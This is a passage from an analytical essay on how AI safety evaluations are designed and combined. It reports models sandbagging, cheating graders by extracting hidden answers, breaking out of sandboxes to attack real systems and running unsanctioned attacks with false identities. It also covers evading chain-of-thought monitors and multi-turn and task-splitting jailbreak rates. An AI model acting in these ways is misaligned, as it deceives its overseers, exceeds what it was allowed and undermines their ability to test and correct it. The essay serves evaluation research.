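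GPT-5.6 Sol also showed no drop in accuracy when it had an incentive to answer incorrectly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports that in a different sandbagging test, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that recognises a test and tries to please the evaluators, but misunderstands what they are measuring, could distort the result in unexpected ways.

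### When a model cheats

Sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is, while cheating usually makes it look more capable. GPT-5.4 exploited shortcuts, a form of cheating known as reward hacking, which roughly doubled METR's first estimate of the model's time horizon.

METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

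METR scored the results in three ways. The estimates below are for a 50% success rate:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where its tasks give reliable results.

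No single scoring rule suits every purpose. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to complete the task honestly, while counting it as a success can credit the model with skills it never used. Someone who worries about cyberattacks may see the cheating as evidence of capability, because breaking into the marking system is a form of hacking. I think evaluators should report all three figures when they differ this much, as METR did.

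METR resolved the uncertainty using benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. Based on this evidence, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. The time-horizon test alone could not have supported that conclusion.

METR was also somewhat reassured by how open the misbehaviour was. OpenAI had found and reported cases of cheating and concealment, which suggested that it would also notice more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR adds that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

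This concern is reasonable, but it makes the results hard to use. If frequent misbehaviour is a problem and rare misbehaviour may be one too, evaluators need another way to tell whether a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour better. METR argues that traditional pre-deployment tests cannot distinguish the two and that evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### How often do models recognise a test?

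Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by reading what the model writes. Apollo Research (2025) describes giving a transcript to a second model, which extracts any quotations that suggest awareness and then classifies the transcript. Apollo estimated a false positive rate below 1% for one set of tests, based on quick checks against a small number of transcripts labelled by people. Sandbagging tests need different instructions because their scenario already contains an exam, and the second model has to distinguish remarks about that exam from suspicion that the scenario itself is a test.

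The method can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down. O'Brien cites tests by UK AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. This is why Apollo treated an apparent improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol with caution. The model expressed awareness in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but it may only have become less likely to write its awareness down.

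Even a full record of a model's reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that in some scenarios an experimental model reasoned about its graders so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

Researchers can also ask models directly whether an interaction is a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by the MATS research programme and Apollo that used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, from simple chats to complex work with tools. Leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real use, but asking the question hints to the model that it might be looking at a test.

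Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, avoided the hint by using linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Linear probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

The researchers built their main probe from questions such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, each paired with a "yes" and a "no" answer. They recorded the model's activations for both answers and averaged the differences, which gave them a direction in the model's activation space. For any new prompt, they measured how far each token's activations pointed in that direction and averaged the results. They classified the prompt as test-like if this average fell on one side of a fixed threshold.

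The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.816 on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which means it would correctly rank a random test prompt against a random real-use prompt about 82% of the time. A random probe scored 0.517, and a classifier based only on prompt length scored 0.584. A probe trained on bare yes-or-no answers reached 0.682, so part of the signal may have little to do with testing.

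Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of deception-test prompts. It classified 37% of the prompts in a set called AI Liar as test-like, compared with 81% in a role-playing set, 94% in a sandbagging set and 100% in an insider-trading set. They suggest that AI Liar had the lowest share because its prompts were more concise and closer to real situations.

This is good evidence that many deception tests look artificial, but weaker evidence about how models behave in them. The probe also responded to structured formatting and to maths questions from real users that resembled benchmark items. The researchers did not test whether Llama acted differently when the probe detected a test, and they acknowledge that Llama may be less aware of being evaluated than the strongest models.

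Other research does link awareness to behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being evaluated and decreased when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. It supports the most important step in the argument for cross-checks, that a model's good behaviour may depend partly on recognising the test.

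### The newest measurements

Evaluation awareness was common in the models of 2026. In May, Apollo Research found a higher rate in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. In February, it had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo mentioned the model's strong evaluation awareness as one reason it could not properly evaluate alignment.

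GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. These figures come from OpenAI's system card and may not be comparable with figures from other cards. OpenAI has published rates of 22.1%, 27.7% and 43% for versions of GPT-5.5, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the version, the tests and the reasoning effort.

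In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo believes that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour do not provide substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra was often aware that it was being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. Across all cases, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misalignment than Sol. As a cross-check, OpenAI repeated the comparison using only cases in which neither model had expressed awareness, and Astra received about 57% fewer.

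The gap didn't shrink, which suggests that expressed awareness didn't cause the improvement. But the counts are small (34 flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol before the exclusion), and the calculation can't remove cases in which Astra was aware but didn't mention it.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do outside a test.

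The result is still worth taking seriously, because a model that mistakes a real environment for a test could do serious damage. UK AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then took actions outside their permitted scope. UK AISI was running follow-up experiments to understand the effect.

### A worked example

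An example with invented numbers shows how much these dependencies can matter. Suppose that before testing, evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. Their test detects the capability in 90% of models that have it and falsely reports it in 5% of models that don't.

Among 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability, and the test would miss 30 of them. It would correctly clear 665 of the 700 without it. Of the 695 models that pass, 30 would have the capability, so a model that passes still has about a 4% chance of being dangerous.

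Now suppose that half of the capable models would sandbag, and that those models always pass. The test clears all 150 of them and misses 15 of the other 150. There are now 830 negative results, of which 165 are wrong, and the remaining risk is about 20%. In general, if p is the prior probability, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and s the share of capable models that sandbag, the remaining risk after a negative result is:

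p × m ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f)), where m = s + (1 − s) × (1 − d)

In this example, sandbagging raises m, the chance that a capable model passes, from 10% to 55%. The evaluators might never notice, because they would probably have measured their 90% detection rate on models that were trying to do well.

A separate sandbagging test could recover much of the lost confidence. Suppose that it catches 80% of the sandbagging models that do not recognise it, catches none that do, and never accuses an honest model. The table shows the risk that remains when a model passes every test it takes:

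| Situation | Models that pass | Capable models among them | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capable models try | 695 | 30 | 4% |
| Half of capable models sandbag; no sandbagging test | 830 | 165 | 20% |
| Sandbagging test added; no model recognises it | 710 | 45 | 6% |
| Sandbagging test added; half of the sandbagging models recognise it | 770 | 105 | 14% |
| Sandbagging test added; all of the sandbagging models recognise it | 830 | 165 | 20% |

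A good sandbagging test removes most of the added risk, but a test that every sandbagging model recognises removes none of it. Evaluators can't tell which kind they have unless they measure whether models recognise the test.

The assumption that half of capable models would sandbag is deliberately high. If only 5% did, the remaining risk would be about 6% even without a sandbagging test. The results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol give some reason to expect a low figure for those models. So the size of the benefit depends on a number that evaluators don't know well. The example also doesn't account for errors shared by several tests, which could make a set of clean results less reassuring than it looks.

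### Sharing results without merging tests

Evaluators can still keep their tests separate. In the example, the capability test and the sandbagging test can have different designers, tasks and scores, as long as someone sees both results before deciding whether the model is safe to release. For GPT-5.5, Apollo tested for sandbagging, UK AISI tested cyber capabilities, and OpenAI could use Apollo's findings to interpret the scores from other tests.

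The gaps in the recent cross-checks came mainly from a lack of access. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it could compare Astra's awareness only with that of the older GPT-5.5. UK AISI could read the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of the two earlier models it used as a baseline, and OpenAI advises caution about comparisons that rely on the reasoning. A merged suite with the same access would have had the same gaps.

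But evaluators need to share more than an overall result. GPT-5.5's expressed awareness on one task rose from 0% to 52% when Apollo added an incentive, so a low rate in one test does not mean a low rate in another. Similarly, a model that makes a full effort on Apollo's questions may not do so on a virology test. The people who run the virology test have to use the same version of the model that the deception testers examined, and check their own transcripts.

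This requires shared methods and records. OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples for sandbagging, refusals, reward hacking and other distortions in every assessment. Since GPT-5, it has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice requires developers to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of deception, including sandbagging, during evaluations. Specialist teams can do all of this and still run separate tests.

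Some developers may be able to skip the cross-check by arguing that their model cannot scheme, since a model without the necessary awareness and stealth could not game the other tests. This argument becomes harder to make as models improve.

The cross-checks may also become less reliable, because most of them depend on a readable chain of thought, and Astra can sandbag undetected when told to. In one OpenAI evaluation, merely telling Astra about a chain-of-thought monitor could lead it to write down much less of its reasoning, which occasionally let it evade the monitor. Transformer quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak as "deeply worried" that monitors are becoming less able to read models' reasoning. He sees no good substitute for this kind of monitoring at present. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations instead, much as Nguyen and colleagues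 did with Llama.

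## What do separate tests miss, and what do combined scenarios miss?

Separate tests can miss harms that depend on several properties coming together in one task. Cross-checks help evaluators interpret a single result, but they don't show what a model does in such a task. Joint scenarios can find these harms, but each scenario covers only one of many combinations, and a failure often has several possible causes.

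### Harms that need several properties at once

Huang and colleagues borrow from theories in psychology and criminology that attribute harmful conduct to a combination of motive, ability and weak control. An AI agent with a tendency to preserve itself does little damage if it can't operate the relevant software, and a highly capable agent without that tendency has no reason to try. If an agent has both the tendency and the ability but can't hide what it is doing, a monitor may catch it in time.

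In one scenario, an agent analyses a dangerous program for a company's security team and is supposed to delete it afterwards. The harmful outcome is that the agent secretly keeps a copy and sends the team a report that leaves this out. A cyber test could show that the agent can handle the program, and a deception test could show that it sometimes writes misleading reports. Neither would show how often it does both in the same job.

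Evaluators might try to work this out by multiplication. Suppose that a harmful outcome requires three steps, and that separate tests find them in 10%, 20% and 50% of cases. Multiplying the three gives 1%. This is correct only if the steps are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one doesn't change the chance of the others. The general rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

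Separate tests measure P(B) and P(C), but the rule uses the chance of B once A has happened and the chance of C once A and B have both happened. These probabilities can differ greatly from the measured ones. The full chain can't occur more often than its rarest step, which occurs in 10% of cases, so the three test results are compatible with any rate from zero to 10%.

One kind of bad behavior may make another more or less likely. A model that has just broken a rule has something to hide, so it may be more likely to mislead its users than it was in a deception test where it had done nothing wrong. But a model might break rules mainly when it sees no sign of a monitor, in which case it would rarely try to evade one.

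### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

If an event occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, evaluators need n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) runs, rounded up.

| Event | Share of runs | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 10% | 29 |
| Second step | 20% | 14 |
| Third step | 50% | 5 |
| Full chain, if the steps are independent | 1% | 299 |
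| Full chain, if the steps tend to occur together | 5% | 59 |
| Full chain, if the first step always leads to the others | 10% | 29 |

Testing the steps separately takes 48 runs, about a sixth of the 299 needed to test the full chain. Each of the three tests can miss its step, so the chance that the 48 runs reveal all three steps is about 88%. The runs also don't measure whether the steps depend on one another, so evaluators would expect the same results whether the full chain never occurred or occurred in one case out of ten.

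Detecting a dangerous chain of steps takes the fewest joint runs when the steps reinforce each other, which is also when multiplying the separate results underestimates the danger. A team that can do only 59 joint runs would probably catch a chain that occurs 5% of the time, but would have less than an even chance of catching one that occurs 1% of the time. Even a modest number of joint runs is therefore a useful way to check whether the steps are independent.

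A model can pass every run of a test and still have a substantial failure rate. If 299 runs produce no failures, evaluators can rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. If 20 runs produce none, they can rule out only a rate above 14%. Huang and colleagues use 20 cases for each scenario, but those cases differ only in surface details such as the context of the task, so they may provide less evidence than 20 distinct situations would. Even a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses if conditions like those in the test came up every time.

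Evaluators can learn more from joint runs by recording every step, not just the final outcome. If the steps are independent, about 30 of the 299 runs would include the first step, six would include the first two, and three would include the whole chain. Large departures from these numbers would reveal dependence.

Evaluators can also start some runs partway through. For example, they could put the model in a situation where it has apparently already broken a rule and measure how often it then lies about it. This gives the conditional probabilities in the formula with much less testing. However, the model may act differently when the evaluators have written the history than when its own actions led to the situation.

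### Which combinations to test

Software testers face a similar problem. A program with ten on/off settings has 1,024 possible configurations, and testing all of them may be impractical. If testers expect each fault to depend on at most two settings, they only need to test every pair of setting values at least once, which six well-chosen tests can do. Combinatorial coverage is the share of all pairs or triples of values that a set of tests includes.

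The same calculation works for the categories in Huang and colleagues' loss-of-control score. The five motives are curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety). The three harmful capabilities are autonomy, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The five forms of evasion are situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

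Taking one item from each list gives 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 triples. Each scenario covers one triple, so the study's 20 scenarios cover at most 27% of them. They can't cover every pair either, because there are 25 ways to match a motive with a form of evasion, but 25 well-chosen scenarios could. Running each triple 299 times would take 22,425 runs per model, compared with the study's 400 cases.

Huang and colleagues chose scenarios to represent four kinds of failure, such as covert scheming and cooperation between AI systems to get round restrictions, and may not have been aiming for full coverage. But if a developer cited a set of this size as evidence of safety, at least 55 of the 75 triples would be untested.

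Combinatorial coverage is also less reassuring for AI models than for ordinary software. A software setting is either on or off, but a model's tendency to deceive can vary with the wording of a request, the stakes and the length of the task. A model could behave well in one scenario and badly in another that tests the same three-way combination. Coverage also doesn't help with properties missing from the lists.

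### Cybersecurity tests that exposed more than capability

Some of the most important evidence about combinations has come from tests meant to measure one property. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown security flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that the models then gained access to the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

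OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation was supposed to measure skill, but it also showed what the models would do with that skill when they found a way out. METR investigated in August and concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The breach combined hacking ability, disregard for the limits of the task and coordination between agents, and a capability score would have captured only the hacking ability.

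A separate alignment test might not have found the problem. Evaluators testing whether a model respects the limits of its task usually have to invent a way around them, which the model may recognise as artificial. In this case the way around them was real, and OpenAI hadn't known about it.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, discusses two alignment issues that came out of these incidents, as well as the containment failures.

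Anthropic found these incidents in its existing records, so it didn't need a new joint scenario. Evaluators who run separate tests can also review their transcripts to catch some of what the tests miss. This takes much less work than designing new scenarios, but it finds only combinations that happen to arise.

UK AISI has since studied this kind of behaviour deliberately. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it ran the model in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody had asked for these attacks, in which Astra also used false identities to deceive simulated developers.

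This outcome required skill, a willingness to exceed the task and, in some cases, deception. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks when UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope.

The figures don't show why Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose both models were equally willing to attack and tried in 30% of runs, with Astra succeeding in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%. The results would almost exactly match UK AISI's. The same results could arise if the models were equally skilled and Astra tried nearly five times as often. UK AISI did find that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity than the older models, which suggests that the difference wasn't only in its ability to complete attacks.

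Astra's requests for permission make it harder to tell why it attacked. Unlike the two older models, which never asked, Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of its attacks may therefore have come more from misjudging what it was authorised to do than from intending to ignore those limits, and the two problems might need different training.

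UK AISI considers Astra's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results, but thinks Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. It also found information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing models, but warns that evaluators need to discover failures that no earlier model has shown.

### Single prompts and whole conversations

Misuse tests have a smaller version of the same problem. Many send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses, but a real attacker can try again, add context or spread the task over several requests. The harm may become visible only when someone looks at all the requests together.

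Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warns against relying on single-prompt tests. It argues that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. The post gives recommendations based on the company's experience rather than reporting an experiment.

Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user, as Jin and colleagues do, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. Business Standard gives the example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals that the user intends to exploit vulnerable people.

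Under Anthropic's scoring rule, a model fails a conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate. This is sensible for severe harms, where one bad reply may be enough to cause harm, but it makes the score depend on the conversation's length. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail about 10% of five-reply conversations and 26% of fifteen-reply conversations. Evaluators should therefore compare models on conversations of similar length.

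The post also criticises refusal rates. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would score well on a test that counts refusals but would fail to direct a person in crisis towards help. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

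Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% in conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose roughly ninefold to nearly 25%.

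Some models failed less often in conversations than on single prompts. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate on single prompts but the lowest rate in conversations, at about 8%. For more than half of the models, the two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points. A buyer who relied on single-prompt scores could easily have chosen the wrong model for an application with long conversations.

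Averages over conversations also hide differences. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) reports that, for a given attack strategy, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points. A model can resist most strategies and still be very vulnerable to one. Testing conversations instead of single prompts adds coverage, but evaluators still need separate results for each strategy.

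Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, found a similar effect with agents that use tools. According to Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*, they tested several leading models on 176 harmful tasks, and some models completed about twice as many when an automated attacker built up to the goal in stages. They also measured how quickly an attack succeeds, which makes comparisons fairer because a longer attack has more chances to work.

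Attack budgets matter a great deal in these comparisons. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) limited every attack to twelve calls to the target model per task. They used 50 harmful multiple-choice biology questions that weak models answered badly and safety-trained models refused. They compared single-prompt attacks, an attack that escalates over a conversation, and attacks that divide the task into separate requests that look harmless.

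The table shows the percentage of questions that each approach answered correctly for three of the seven models:

| Target model | Direct request | Best single-prompt attack | Escalating conversation | Divided task (improved version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 84.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

With equal budgets, the escalating conversation did worse than the best single-prompt attack on six of the seven models. This suggests that conversations may do better in other studies partly because they give the attacker more attempts, although twelve calls may also be too few for gradual escalation to work well.

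Dividing the task made the biggest difference for GPT-5, which refused nearly all the direct requests. That test alone would have made it look almost perfectly safe on these questions. Direct requests already revealed the weakness in o3-mini, which answered most of them. Combined tests thus seem most valuable for models that do well on the separate ones. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because an attacker will guess some multiple-choice answers correctly.

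Brown and colleagues come close to a fair comparison, but they compare attacks within one family of tests rather than comparing separate capability, deception and misuse tests with joint scenarios of equal total cost. Huang and colleagues ran both separate tests and joint scenarios on the same models, but they examined whether the separate tests predicted the results of the joint scenarios, not which approach found more failures per dollar.

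Such a comparison would need to keep the content the same. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a study in which researchers gave three assistants the same user messages separately, combined in one prompt, or as a five-turn conversation. Any difference in the replies must then come mainly from how the messages were combined. Evaluators could do the same with the steps of a harmful task and run each version the same number of times.

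### What a narrow test does better

UK AISI's Zero Energy test shows how much work a good capability evaluation can take. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a specialist security company helped build the test and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The test took five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

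GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence. Evaluators therefore needed few runs to establish the capability, but would have needed many more to find a tendency that appears in 1% of cases.

The narrow goal also made the result easier to interpret. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so filters can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. The institute could also list the ways the test was easier than a real attack. For instance, no security team was there to respond, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than intended. The effect of such a mistake would have been harder to judge in a scenario that also measured motive and concealment.

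Adding those properties at the same depth would be expensive. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 299 runs would cost about $50,000. Doing 299 runs for each of the 75 triples would cost about $3.8 million per model. A large developer could afford that, but if every scenario took five months to build, one team would need more than 31 years to build them all. Teams could reuse parts of earlier scenarios, but probably not enough to make full coverage practical.

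Specialist knowledge is another reason to keep tests separate. Anthropic recommends that measurement specialists work with experts in the relevant subject, such as biologists or psychologists, who can identify realistic risks and decide what a good answer looks like. Even experts in the same field can disagree. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites another study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 single replies from four models and agreed poorly because they had different clinical approaches. A scenario that combined mental health, deception and cybersecurity would need experts from each field to agree about a much longer record.

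Joint scenarios can also hide a weakness that a separate test would reveal. Huang and colleagues count only failures that their monitor (an older model called GPT-4.1) misses, so an agent that attempted the task every time but always got caught would have a failure rate of zero. A later version that was slightly better at concealment could fail in most cases, and developers who looked only at the joint result would have had no warning.

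The scenarios may also supply some of the properties they are supposed to test. In the example of the dangerous program, the agent's instructions tell it to keep the hidden copy. The result is still useful because a safe agent should refuse, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have formed the plan itself. A separate propensity test without that instruction would help distinguish following a harmful instruction from forming the plan independently.

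### Moving from broad searches to fixed tests

OpenAI uses open-ended searches to find failures and narrower tests to track them. Its *How we measure alignment* describes AI "auditor" agents that change a task or environment, observe how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials to complete their work and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI checks such findings, then turns them into fixed evaluations, which it can use to compare models and see whether a correction has worked.

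Anthropic similarly writes simulated deployments in which an agent's failure could plausibly cause harm, and runs them with Petri, its open-source auditing tool. Neither approach tries to cover every combination. A search that adapts to the model's responses can focus on areas where failures seem likely, but it doesn't reliably estimate how common failures are, because it targets the worst cases.

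Fixed tests give rates that are easier to compare, but those rates may not match real use. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they are graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. This is surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. The tests overstated how often these models would ignore a warning, but they were still useful for comparing models, because models with better test scores tended to behave better in production.

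## Do several tests give more protection than one?

A second test for the same danger adds protection only if it catches dangerous models that the first test misses, so it adds less when the two tests tend to miss the same models. Tests for other dangers don't add this protection. A suite with ten cyber tests and one biology test still has only one chance to catch a model that is dangerous in biology.

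### Overlapping misses

Suppose that two tests each miss a share p of dangerous models, and that r is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if a miss on one test doesn't change the chance of a miss on the other, and 1 if both tests always miss the same models. The chance that both miss is:

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The p² is the result for independent tests, and the rest of the formula adds the overlap. The table shows what happens when each test misses 20% of dangerous models, so that the first test misses 200 out of 1,000:

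| Correlation r | Both tests miss | Of those 200 models, the second test catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 160 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 80 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

Evaluators can get more protection than two independent tests would give if they design the second test around the weaknesses of the first. For example, refusals can hide a model's knowledge in an ordinary biology exam, but not in a test of a version trained to refuse less. The correlation is then negative. In this example it could fall as low as −0.25, and then no dangerous model would pass both tests.

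Extra tests soon stop helping if all the tests share a fault. Suppose a shared fault lets one in nine dangerous models pass every test, and each test independently misses 10% of the other dangerous models. Each test then misses 20% of all dangerous models, and the correlation between any two tests' misses is 0.5.

| Number of tests | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with the shared fault |
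|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% |

No number of extra tests can bring the misses below 11.1%. Removing the fault would leave two tests that together miss only 1%.

Evaluators could estimate the correlation by running both tests on models they know to be dangerous, such as versions deliberately trained to be so. If each test missed 20 models out of 100, about four models missed by both would suggest that the tests' misses are independent, and about 12 would suggest a correlation of 0.5. But a developer may have only a few such models, and they may be too similar to give a good estimate.

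### More tests, more false alarms

Every extra test also adds a chance of wrongly flagging a safe model as dangerous. If any one of 20 independent tests can block a release, and each wrongly flags 5% of safe models, the chance of blocking a safe model is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

Evaluators could make each test harder to fail. But to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, they would have to set each of the 20 tests to flag only about 0.26% of safe models, and each test would then miss many more dangerous ones. If the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width, a test that misses 20% of dangerous models at a 5% false-alarm rate would miss about 62% at 0.26%. If each test covers a different danger, the other tests would not make up for those misses.

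Fewer safe models fail a suite of tests when the tests' errors are correlated. If all 20 tests gave false alarms for the same 5% of safe models, only that 5% would fail any of them. A suite with few false alarms may therefore have accurate tests, or its tests may share errors and so also miss the same dangers.

Several tests can raise the same false alarm because of contamination, which means that a model has already seen the test questions or can find the answers online. If the tests reuse the same public questions, they could all make the model look more capable than it is. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model reproduces details of a task before solving it.

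### Three rules for acting on the results

A developer who runs several tests needs a rule for combining the results. The developer could block release if the model fails any test, block it only if the model fails every test, or respond to a failure with a deeper test. The next table compares these rules for tests that each miss 20% of dangerous models and falsely flag 5% of safe ones. The deeper test misses 5% of dangerous models and falsely flags 1% of safe ones, and all errors are independent.

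| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 5% |
| Two tests, any failure blocks | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two tests, all must fail | 36% | 0.25% |
| A failure triggers the deeper test | 24% | 0.05% |
| The same, with a more sensitive first test | 9.75% | 0.2% |

Blocking a model that fails any test catches more dangerous models than blocking only those that fail two. If 5% of models are dangerous, it is the better rule whenever releasing a dangerous model is at least six times as bad as blocking a safe one, which is probably true of tests for severe harms. But the rule's advantage depends on the tests missing dangerous models independently. If the correlation between misses is 0.5, the rule releases 12% of dangerous models, compared with 4% if misses are independent.

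A deeper test prevents most false alarms, but it can't catch dangerous models that passed the first test, because it is never run on them. The last row therefore assumes that the first test has a lower bar for concern, so it misses only 5% of dangerous models but gives false alarms for 20% of safe ones. The developer then has to run the deeper test on about a quarter of its models, which may be affordable if the first test is cheap.

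The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice in industry. Developers may start with part of a benchmark and run all of it if the early results come close to an area of concern. They may also decide in advance how large an improvement will trigger a fuller assessment. The Forum says developers may deliberately include too many models at this stage, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running unnecessary tests.

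Some assessments have a good reason to count a model as high risk only if it fails every test. In a bottleneck assessment, a model that lacks even one ability essential to an attack may count as low risk, however strong its other abilities are. This works only if the missing ability is essential and attackers can't get it elsewhere. The Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas and another that is good at implementing them. Each could pass the assessment alone, but an attacker who used both would have everything needed.

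### Shared budgets and harnesses

Tests that use the same protocol can share its errors. The clearest evidence comes from UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, in which seven models attempted a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%. Attackers could get this improvement without special skill by spending more money.

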